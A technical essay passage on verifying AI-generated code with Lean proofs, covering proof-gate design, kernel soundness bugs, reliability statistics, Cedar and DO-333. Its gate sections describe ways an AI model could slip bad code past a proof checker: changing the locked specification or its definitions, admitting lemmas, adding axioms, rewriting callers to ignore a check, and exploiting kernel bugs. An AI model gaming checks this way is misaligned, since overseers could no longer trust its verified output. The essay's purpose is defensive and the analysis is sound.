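A common objection is that specifications will not become cheaper as quickly as proofs. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move there, but he argues that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 figures support him on that point. Klein and his co-authors estimated that a similar new kernel would take about 8 person-years, of which roughly 2.2 would go into the kernel itself. If the specifications again took 0.5, about 5.3 would remain for the proof. Suppose AI reduced the cost of the proof by 99%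 and changed nothing else. The total would then be

2.2 + 0.5 + 0.05 ≈ 2.8 person-years.

The additional effort required for verification would fall from 5.8 person-years to about 0.55, even though writing specifications would take as much work as before. Specifications would then account for nine tenths of the additional effort, so eliminating the remaining proof work would save very little more.

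This calculation probably underestimates the effort that specifications take. The half person-year covers writing them, by experts working with the kernel's designers. The team corrected many mistakes in them only because a proof attempt had failed, and people then had to decide what the kernel should do. The team spent another 4.1 person-years on security proofs, partly to show that the long specification implies something users want. AI may take over much of that proof work, but people still have to choose which properties to prove, and for many programs they may disagree.

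The evidence that verification is becoming mainstream is much weaker than the evidence that proofs are cheaper. Cade Metz of The New York Times describes several companies that want to cut the time it takes to verify an application from years to hours or days, but this is still a goal, not a measured result. Kleppmann himself mentions another obstacle, that users often bear the cost of bugs instead of the developers who would have to pay for the proof.

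Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how far their results will carry over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch. Asymptotic has used Rust-Prover on code for the Solana blockchain since June 2026, so it could help answer this by publishing how many hours people spend writing and checking those specifications.

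## Using a proof check to accept or reject AI-generated code

A proof gate is a rule that code enters a system only if a proof that it meets an approved specification passes the proof checker. Kleppmann expects developers to accept AI-generated code without reading it once proofs take little work to produce, which would be reckless without a proof gate. If nobody reads the code or its proof, the gate has to handle misleading proofs as well as mistaken ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain errors, from malicious ones, which trick the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious. This is sensible even when there is no intent to deceive, because a system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts will keep a misleading proof as readily as a real one.

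The procedure has seven steps:

1. People approve the specification and lock it where the model cannot change it.
2. The model submits a program and a proof.
3. The gate rejects the submission if it changes the specification, adds axioms or contains admitted proofs.
4. A separate process rechecks the whole proof from scratch.
5. A second, independently written checker does the same.
6. The build system compiles the release from exactly the source that passed.
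7. Engineers test the code outside the verification boundary.

An axiom is an unproved statement that a proof may use. Lean has three standard axioms, and an admitted proof shows up as an additional one. If a program can be proved only against a different specification, the request to change the specification goes back to the people in step 1.

Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that performs steps 3 to 5 for Lean. Lean's developers first built it to judge AI systems in a mathematics competition, but it can also check proofs about programs.

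### One change to a permission check

Suppose a company lets employees read a document if they own it or belong to a group on its reader list. Suspended employees may read nothing. The existing check compares each of an employee's groups with every group on the list. For an employee in 200 groups and a list of 500, that can take 100,000 comparisons, so the company asks an AI model for a faster version. The specification is:

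for every user u and document d, check(u, d) = true exactly when u is not suspended and either u owns d or some group on d's reader list contains u.

The statement says "exactly when" because a function that refuses everybody would satisfy "only when". Two people who know the company's policy test the statement on concrete cases, such as a suspended owner, and approve it. They put the statement and every definition it uses in a challenge file that the model cannot write to. The file leaves the body of the function and the proof of the theorem blank.

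The model's first program goes through both lists together, moving forward in the one whose current group number is lower. This takes at most 700 steps, but it works only if the lists are sorted. If the employee's groups are [5,2] and the reader list is [2,7], the program compares 5 with 2, moves past the 2 on the reader list and never finds that both contain 2. The model therefore cannot prove the theorem. It adds the assumption that both lists are sorted, proves the new statement and submits that.

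The gate rejects the submission because the statement differs from the locked one. Comparing only the theorem's text would not be enough, because the model could have left the text intact and redefined "suspended" so that it applied to nobody. Comparator therefore compares every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly.

The two people who approved the specification review the proposed assumption that callers pass sorted lists, and they reject it. The company's database currently returns groups in order, but nobody has guaranteed that it always will. If the order changed, employees would lose access to documents they are entitled to read. Accepting the assumption would also have required someone to prove that every caller meets it.

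The second program stores the reader list in a hash table, so it can look up each of the employee's groups without searching the whole list. The program is correct for every input, but its proof needs a lemma about the hash table that the model fails to prove within its budget. The model admits the lemma without proof and proves the rest. The editor still shows Lean's blue check marks beside the main theorem, because they appear even when a lemma it uses is incomplete. The list of axioms shows the gap, and would have done the same for the admitted modules in libcrux if they had been written in Lean.

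The gate rejects the program although nothing is wrong with it. A faulty program could have left the same gap, and the gate cannot tell the two apart. The company keeps using the old check, so it loses some speed but no security.

The third program sorts copies of both lists before going through them. That takes about 7,000 steps, still far fewer than 100,000. Lean's library has the facts about sorting that the proof requires, and the model completes the proof. The statement matches, and the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

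The recheck in step 4 has to run separately from the build because building a Lean file can execute arbitrary code, including code that adds a theorem without the kernel checking it. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the result to a simple file format. It then passes every definition and proof to a fresh copy of the kernel outside the sandbox. Comparator also requires that nobody has compiled the submission beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. For step 5, Comparator can run nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, the documentation of a public benchmark for Lean proofs, describes an acceptance check that always requires both kernels.

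### From the accepted proof to the running program

The benchmark also records which version of Lean checked each submission and the exact version of the problem set. A company needs the same record for its source code and libraries so that the build system compiles what the gate checked. A library update can change the meaning of a locked specification without anyone editing it, for example if the definition of a set or a list changes. The benchmark's maintainers confirm that their problem statements compile with two sets of library versions, but they do not check that the statements mean the same in both. The people who approved a specification should therefore review library updates too.

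A program compiled from the right source may still not follow its proved definition, because Lean lets programmers attach a faster implementation to a definition. Proofs are about the definition, but the compiled program runs the replacement, and the kernel never compares the two. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a tool similar to Comparator that cannot easily detect such replacements in the files it reads, and recommends searching the source code for them. A proof check used to accept or reject AI-generated code should forbid the model from adding any replacements.

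One of the standard library's own replacements was wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For certain extreme positions, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits found the fault with GPT-5.6, derived a contradiction from it, and used that to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the associated memory fault about three hours after the report and the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code five days after it.

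A gate that checks the axiom list would have rejected that proof. The proof used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without proof, and each use adds an axiom to the list. But checking the list doesn't protect an ordinary program that calls the faulty function. A proof about that program would use only the function's definition, so it would pass every kernel and still not describe what the program does.

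Step 7 tests the code that supplies data to the permission check. Suppose the service stores each employee's suspension status for ten minutes to reduce database load. In a test, a newly suspended employee can still open documents. The theorem remains true because the check returned the correct result for the outdated status it received. Both bugs in lean-zip were also outside the proved code, so code that passes the gate still needs these tests.

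### Conditions for relying on a gate

People who know what the code is meant to do must approve the specification before a proof check is used to accept the code. The model that wrote the specification cannot replace them, because models sometimes approve their own faulty specifications, as GPT-5.3-Codex did in tests by Agarwal and colleagues.

The theorem must also cover the whole critical property, which is that nobody sees a document without the company's permission. If a search feature displays extracts without calling `check`, documents leak even though the proof about `check` is valid. The locked file should therefore contain a theorem about every function that releases a document's contents.

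Gate software can make such a gap easy to miss. SafeVerify normally requires existing functions to stay unchanged, but it allows changes to any function that depends on one the model must fill in. If `openDocument` calls `check` and the model must fill in `check`, the model can also rewrite `openDocument` to ignore the result. SafeVerify's documentation suggests preventing this by passing `check` to `openDocument` as an input, so that the code of `openDocument` no longer depends on the missing part.

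A proof check does not establish properties that the theorem leaves out. In an example from Comparator's documentation, a contestant has to supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The organisers want "true" or "false", but the Riemann hypothesis itself also meets the requirement. In the same way, the model could resubmit the company's slow permission check with a proof. Somebody has to measure the speed separately, and Comparator's developers require an additional review whenever a submission fills in a definition.

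The third condition is that the company knows its verification boundary. It needs a list of everything it trusts without proof, including the compiler, the database code and the gate itself, and someone responsible for each item.

Finally, rejection must be safe. The company could keep its slow check indefinitely, but if the change had been an urgent repair to a check that let outsiders in, rejecting a correct repair would leave the documents exposed until somebody found a proof. The company has to decide in advance how to handle such cases, for example by closing the service to outsiders or letting two engineers approve a temporary repair, because under pressure the easiest solution is to switch the gate off.

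### Submissions that satisfy the checker and not the task

Of the measurements of weakened tasks in earlier sections, the largest concerns contracts that AI systems wrote themselves. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that 23.6% of the programs Verus had accepted with such contracts failed a test. Many of the flaws in these contracts were presumably unintentional, but a gate that accepted the contracts would still have let the programs through. Locking an approved specification prevents a program from passing because the AI wrote a weak contract.

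People also commonly evade a proof check by changing the statement or assuming extra axioms. A participant on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, mentions these as the usual objections when somebody claims an implausible proof. The participant wanted fixed challenge files for Comparator so that everyone would have the same clear target.

Ordinary automated checks have missed unfinished proofs. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), Jason Rute wrote that some "non-proofs" would apparently have passed the automated checks of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, under Lean 4.9.0, though human review or a listing of the axioms would have exposed them. Kevin Buzzard expected Mathlib's checks to catch one of the tricks, because they reject tactics that leave messages in the finished file. A few days later, participants in another Lean Zulip discussion (2025) called for a checker that compares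 each proof with a reference statement and does not rely on Lean's usual command for listing axioms, which is part of the user interface and may have its own bugs.

SafeVerify has special versions for rechecking the published solutions of several AI provers, including DeepSeek Prover V2 and Seed Prover, under the older Lean releases those systems used. These versions show that users wanted more assurance than the provers' own reports that Lean had accepted the solutions, though they aren't evidence that any of the solutions were bad.

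A model's persistence makes even rare failures of a gate important. If a misleading submission has a probability p of passing, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in 100,000 and n is 10,000, that is about 10%. A company can limit the number of attempts. It can also save the rejected ones, since repeated attempts to alter a definition would be worth investigating.

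### Faults in the proof checkers

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the kernels that do the rechecking. A single soundness bug, a fault that lets a kernel accept a false theorem, is enough for any program to pass, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything except the kernel. They added features to the kernel that made it faster but also introduced some soundness bugs. Rocq has had such bugs periodically, which Carneiro attributes to the many interacting features of its kernel. In 2026, people using Claude found seven more.

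Lean's best-known case began on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number n eventually leads to 1 under a repeated procedure that halves n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Kumar's proof contained no steps assumed without proof, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

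De Moura later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check part of certain nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values, and it is nested if it occurs inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates nested types into simpler ones, and the translation dropped some components before the kernel had checked them. Nanoda did check those components, but its older version lacked a different check, and the proof exploited both gaps.

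Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Nanoda's fault had been fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Lean's release notes from *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* to *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describe eight confirmed soundness bugs, including one in the runtime that the kernel depends on. The dates are when the fixes were first released.

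| Fixed in 2026 | Class of error | What stopped it before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for stray variables in one kind of definition | Comparator |
| 28 July | Missing type check in nested inductive types (the Collatz case) | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Fault in the system that divides code into modules | Comparator |
| 10 August | Clash with names that the kernel uses internally | Comparator |
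| 10 August | Failure to recognise that some types are logical statements | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Results of equality checks that depended on earlier checks | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Failure to reject some terms with malformed types | Probably Lean4Lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Overflow of a counter in the runtime's memory management | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

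Three of these bugs did not affect users of Comparator, even those who checked proofs with Lean's kernel alone. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* explains that some faults require hostile code in the same process as the kernel, while others survive export to a separate checker. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped four of the remaining five bugs. The exception was the bug involving malformed types, where, according to *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean's kernel.

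AI models helped find at least five of the eight. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three, which he had found with the company's internal models. Carneiro had written in 2024 that testing does little against soundness bugs, because they occur where developers never thought an error was possible. Models that deliberately search for faults may have made testing more useful than he expected. The same ability would help a model trying to get a bad program past the proof check.

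### Several checkers or a smaller kernel

In his postmortem, de Moura argues that independent checkers still work, because the false disproof needed two different bugs in two programs. The organisation that develops Lean agrees in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, promising to invest in more independent kernels and urging anyone who has to check malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. A second check is also fast. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), a user asked why nanoda was almost twice as fast as Lean's own kernel on Mathlib, and Bailey answered that nanoda only checks proofs.

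The number of checkers matters less than their independence. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a separate kernel written in Lean, but its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel, so it shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof. It also runs on Lean's runtime. Nanoda shares neither the code nor the runtime, but it had the same bug in handling malformed types. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules may well make mistakes in the same places.

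Paulson is associated with the opposite remedy, a smaller kernel. He raises the question in the title of his Machine Logic blog post about the false disproof, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, but acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. Carneiro lists nested inductive types and a built-in way of extracting the fields of a record among the features that Lean 4 added to the kernel for speed. Three of the eight bugs concern these two features, which supports the case for a smaller kernel. Isabelle/HOL constructs its inductive types from simpler principles outside the kernel, which checks each step, so a mistake in the construction normally makes a definition fail instead of letting a false theorem pass.

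A smaller kernel would not have prevented the counter overflow, which was in the runtime. Moving features out of Lean's kernel would also make proofs longer and checking slower. Redesigning a kernel on which a large mathematical library depends would take a long time, whereas a company can add nanoda to its gate today, so de Moura's remedy is the practical one for existing gates. Paulson's smaller kernel is more attractive for a new proof assistant, because it would also make every independent checker easier to write.

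A third possibility is to prove a kernel correct. Carneiro wrote the Lean4Lean kernel in Lean partly so that people could prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. While preparing the correctness proof, he found an error in his earlier work on Lean's logic. The error does not affect the result that the logic is consistent, but it invalidated the proofs of some properties needed to prove the kernel correct, so those properties are conjectures again.

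A company should keep every accepted program together with its proof and specification, whichever checkers it uses. When somebody finds a soundness bug in a checker, the company can then install the repaired kernel and recheck every stored proof. Any proof that depended on the bug will fail, and engineers will know which program to withdraw.

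## When a proof is worth more than testing and review

For most programs, testing and review cost less than proof and often give enough assurance. Proof is worth the extra cost when a failure would be very damaging and neither testing nor review can give good reason to believe that failure is rare.

### What failure-free testing shows

Suppose a program fails on a randomly chosen run with probability p. A team runs it n times on independent inputs drawn from real use and sees no failure. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p grows. The team can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. The largest value that remains is

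p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the team can claim that the program fails at most once in 1,000 runs. The same rule works for hours of operation, as long as the failure rate stays constant.

Aviation needs much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the usual target of one failure in 10⁹ hours using the example of a fleet of 100 aircraft, which together fly about 10⁷ hours before they retire. If ten systems on each aircraft can each cause a catastrophe in ten ways, and the fleet should never suffer one, each of these 100 failures may occur only about once in 10⁹ hours. A team would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing to show this, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

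*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers, among other methods, reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how it falls as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program had failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to their target, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

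Their calculation requires less testing for programs that seldom have to act. A flight controller processes ten inputs a second, so it has many chances to fail in ten hours. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. Few programs that control a machine in real time receive inputs this rarely. Littlewood concludes more generally, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of statistical testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands.

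Even a modest claim based on testing holds only if the tests resemble real use, somebody recognises every wrong result, and the program doesn't change afterwards. A team that releases a new version every week has to start its testing again each time, unless it can show that the change doesn't matter.

An attacker breaks the first condition. If q(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, then

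p = the sum of q(x) over all inputs x on which the program fails.

Suppose a program fails on a single 64-bit number. A billion tests with random numbers would almost certainly miss it, and the resulting bound of three failures in a billion runs would be correct for random numbers. But an attacker who finds the number in the code can send it every time and make the program fail on every run. More random tests would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to inputs the attacker chooses. A proof covers every permitted input, so it holds no matter who chooses them.

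### The probability that a program is perfect

A proof doesn't reduce the estimated failure rate to zero, because the specification or one of the assumptions may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by asking how likely it is that a program is perfect, by which they mean that it will never suffer a critical failure however long people use it. A program with a valid proof can still be imperfect in this sense. For one program,

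P(failure on a run) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on a run, if imperfect).

If a program has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect version would fail once in 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of failure is one in 100,000 per run. Proof mainly lowers the chance of imperfection, while failure-free testing provides evidence about how often an imperfect version would fail. If an attacker can find the fault and trigger it at will, an imperfect version fails almost every time, and the estimate rises to about 1%. Only lowering the chance of imperfection can then reduce the estimate, which is the strongest reason to prove the correctness of code that strangers can reach.

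The chance of imperfection is a degree of belief. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed component, but they admit that nobody has experience in assigning such values. The history of verified software is a reason for caution, since the cache bug made seL4 imperfect by their definition for more than a decade.

#### Two channels

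Many critical systems don't rely on a single program. At the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, either of two separate systems can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators asked only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. This gives

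P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying p_A by p_B is correct only if, for given values of both, A's failure on this demand is independent of whether B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby defend this assumption by pointing out that perfection concerns all demands at once, so A's failure on one of them gives no information about whether B is perfect. This argument doesn't apply to two ordinary programs, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

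In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and beliefs about them can be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the reactor, an assessor should also have less confidence in B, whose developers may have worked from the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in one probability C and assume that both channels fail whenever a shared fault exists. The bound becomes

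P(both fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻² as cautious values, which gives

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. If a better proof lowered p_B to 10⁻⁴, the result would be about 10⁻⁵. The proof would have become a hundred times more convincing, but the estimate would only have halved, because C now accounts for nearly all of it. C is also the number with the least evidence behind it. British nuclear regulators recommend never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, whatever the evidence.

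In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used the output of whichever one it rated healthier. The selected computer calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed. The fault was in the rule for rating a computer's health, so a proof that each component met its own requirements would not have revealed it.

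### What reviewers find

Reviewers can question the specification, which a proof takes as given. A reviewer might have asked, for example, why the password-reset link described earlier still worked after use. Reviewers also notice misleading names, needless complexity and features that nobody wants. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the defects that reviewers found in industrial and student code. About three quarters had no effect on what the program visibly did but made the code harder to understand or change, so a proof of functional correctness would not have revealed them.

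Review can also compete with testing at finding ordinary faults. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. The professionals found more faults by reading the code than by either of two testing methods, while the students' results were mixed. Reading was best for finding faults in the interfaces between parts of a program, and tests derived from the specification were best for finding faults in control flow. The programs were tiny by present standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well careful reading works on large systems.

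Review exposed 12 of the 14 specification errors in AuXSpec's reference problems, while proof attempts exposed 5. The specifications were short, and reviewing a short specification mainly involves comparing a formula with an English text. Proof would probably compare better with review on long code with many rare cases.

All these figures come from people who had time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose technical head asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) up to April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

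| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They didn't count the faults reviewers found, so nobody can tell from their data how many more faults reviewers missed. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending on it. Still, anyone comparing proof with review should use the review a team will actually carry out. If only a fifth of changes receive a comment from a person, a study of careful readers overstates how well that team's review works.

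### Methods between testing and proof

Several methods use some of the techniques of proof but take less work. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a general statement, such as that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and a tool tests it on many generated inputs. A proof would need the same statement, so the team can reuse it if they later decide to prove it. A failing input also shows that the statement or the code is wrong before anyone spends days on a proof.

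Bounded model checking, described earlier, covers every input up to a limit. This can be enough to cover a whole program. For example, an internet address in the common four-number format has at most 15 characters. If a parser rejects anything longer before doing any other work, checking all texts of up to 15 characters covers the whole parser. For a program that processes files of any length, a similar check covers only files up to the limit, so longer files still need testing.

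#### Cedar

Differential testing against a proved model is the most ambitious of these methods, and AWS's policy language Cedar is its best-documented case. A Cedar policy permits or forbids certain actions. The software allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote each main component twice, as a simple model in Lean and as fast production code in Rust. They proved properties of the model, for example that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. Then they generated millions of policies and requests, ran both versions on them and investigated every disagreement.

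The Lean model has about 1,700 lines, and its proofs have 5,700. The Rust code for the same components has about 11,600 lines, and the team proved nothing about it directly. In 2024 the team thought the tools for verifying Rust were too limited. It also didn't want to run code generated from Lean, because few programmers know Lean and faults in the generated code would be hard to trace. Proofs now take much less effort because of AI, so a team starting today might decide differently.

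| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Trying to prove properties of the model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 |

The proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. One bug made the validator run forever on certain policies. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it finishes, and the team found the bug while writing that proof. Random tests had missed it because the generator almost never produced such a policy.

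A disagreement between the model and the code doesn't show which is wrong. In one case the model was wrong, because it rejected "::", a valid abbreviation for an internet address. In another, neither was clearly right. Cedar once had a function for the length of a text, which the model and the code calculated differently because "length" can mean bytes, code points or visible characters. The team concluded that the function would confuse users and removed it. The comparison showed that the intended meaning of "length" was unclear, which a proof against either definition would have hidden.

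Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed, including the validator's endless loop:

- Three were in functions that the tests never called.
- Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generator did not produce systematically.
- Three needed inputs that the generator could produce in principle but had not.

One bug in the last group was in the Rust code for "in", the operation that checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on it. A proof that the Rust code refines the model would have exposed the bug, but the theorems about the model couldn't. The list includes only bugs that somebody eventually found by other means, and it ends in 2024.

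*Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that by 2026 the team was running about 100 million of these comparisons every night. If the inputs were independent samples of real requests, one night without a disagreement would show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate was below about three in 100 million (the rule of 3/n). But a program generates the inputs and steers them towards code it has not yet exercised, so this bound doesn't apply. A night's testing would also have about a 90% chance of missing a fault triggered by one generated input in a billion.

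Extending the method has so far taken little time. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that it took one working day to model five Cedar policy analysis tools in Lean and prove them correct. One of these tools checks whether a policy denies every request. Three later extensions of the proofs to new language features took four to eight days each. These are an AWS developer's own figures, and they exclude the work of building the framework that made this speed possible.

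### A rule for deciding

Littlewood and Rushby calculate risk by multiplying how often a failure occurs by what it costs. A decision about proof needs the same product, limited to the failures that the proof would prevent. Over T years, proving a component is worthwhile if

T × λ × r × L > S + P.

Here λ is the expected number of serious failures per year with the testing and review the team would do anyway, r is the share of those failures a proof would prevent, and L is the cost of one failure. S is the cost of writing, checking and updating the specification for T years, and P is the cost of the first proof and all later repairs.

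The following figures are illustrative rather than measured, although the cost of the core's proof is roughly in line with seL4's cost per line. They cover ten years for two components of 10,000 lines each. The first is a stable core that keeps different customers' data separate, and the second is an online shop's ordering application that changes every week. The last column concerns a single rule for that application, that no customer pays twice for the same order.

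| | Isolation core | Whole application | Rule against double payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per year (λ) | 0.02 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share prevented (r) | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Cost of a failure (L) | $100 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Loss avoided in ten years | $10 million | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Specification (S) | $1 million | $1.5 million | $20,000 |
| Proof and repairs by hand (P) | $6 million | $7.5 million | $350,000 |
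| Net benefit, proof by hand | $3 million | −$8.6 million | −$270,000 |
| Net benefit, proof at a tenth of the price | $8.4 million | −$1.85 million | $45,000 |
| Net benefit, free proof | $9 million | −$1.1 million | $80,000 |

Proving the core is worthwhile as long as P is below $9 million, so it was worth doing even before AI made proofs cheaper. Proving the whole application would not be worthwhile even if proofs were free, because the team would have to rewrite the specification almost every week, and that alone would cost more than the failures it would prevent. The rule against double payment is short and survives most changes. Proving it by hand would cost too much, but a proof becomes worthwhile once P falls below $80,000, a little under a quarter of the price by hand. Cheaper proofs may therefore matter most for single rules in ordinary software.

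λ is the hardest input to estimate, because a failure serious enough to justify a proof has usually not happened yet. For the core, a proof by hand breaks even when λ is 0.014, or about one failure in 71 years. At a tenth of the price, it breaks even when λ is 0.0032, or about one failure in 310 years. Nobody can tell these rates apart by observing one company for a few years, especially when failures depend on whether an attacker finds a bug. A team should therefore try several values of λ, and it can be more confident in a decision that stays the same across them.

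The owner's decision also depends on who would bear the loss. If the core's owner would bear only a tenth of the $100 million and its customers the rest, the owner would avoid a loss of just $1 million. That would cover the cost of the specification but none of the proof, even though the owner and customers together would still benefit from it.

Finally, even when a proof has a positive net benefit, another method may have a larger one. Suppose the core's developers copied Cedar's approach for $2 million in total and avoided 70% of the loss that a full proof would. (Disselkoen and colleagues list 30 bugs that Cedar's random tests either found or missed. The tests found 21, or 70%, although a share of bugs isn't a share of losses.) The net benefit would be $7 million − $2 million = $5 million, compared with $3 million for a full proof by hand. The full proof becomes the better choice when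 P falls below $4 million. If most of the danger comes from attackers, who look for the inputs that random tests miss, 70% is too optimistic and the full proof is the better choice even at some prices above $4 million.

### What proof can replace in aviation

A proof costs less overall if it replaces other work. Aviation has explicit rules for this. Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, guidance that regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Under this guidance, they review requirements, design and code, test the executable program against its requirements, and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Even this coverage can't guarantee correct results. For example, a line that divides by a variable may pass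 every test if none sets the variable to zero.

DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, describes when developers may use formal methods instead of reviews and tests. A proof can replace a review if it establishes the same thing, for instance that the code complies with a formally stated design. It can also replace tests of the code against its detailed requirements. If the proof is about source code, the developers must show separately that the compiled program keeps the proved property.

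Once proofs replace these tests, measuring test coverage no longer makes sense. The developers must instead show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or code without a purpose. They must also justify every assumption and explain why the method never reports a false property as true.

The cost of the tests and reviews that a proof replaces counts as a saving in the decision rule. If a proof of the isolation core spared its developers $2 million of such work over ten years, the proof would be worth up to $11 million instead of $9 million. The saving is limited because people still have to judge whether the formal requirements express what the aircraft needs. DO-333 also still requires some tests on the actual flight computer, since a proof relies on a model of it.
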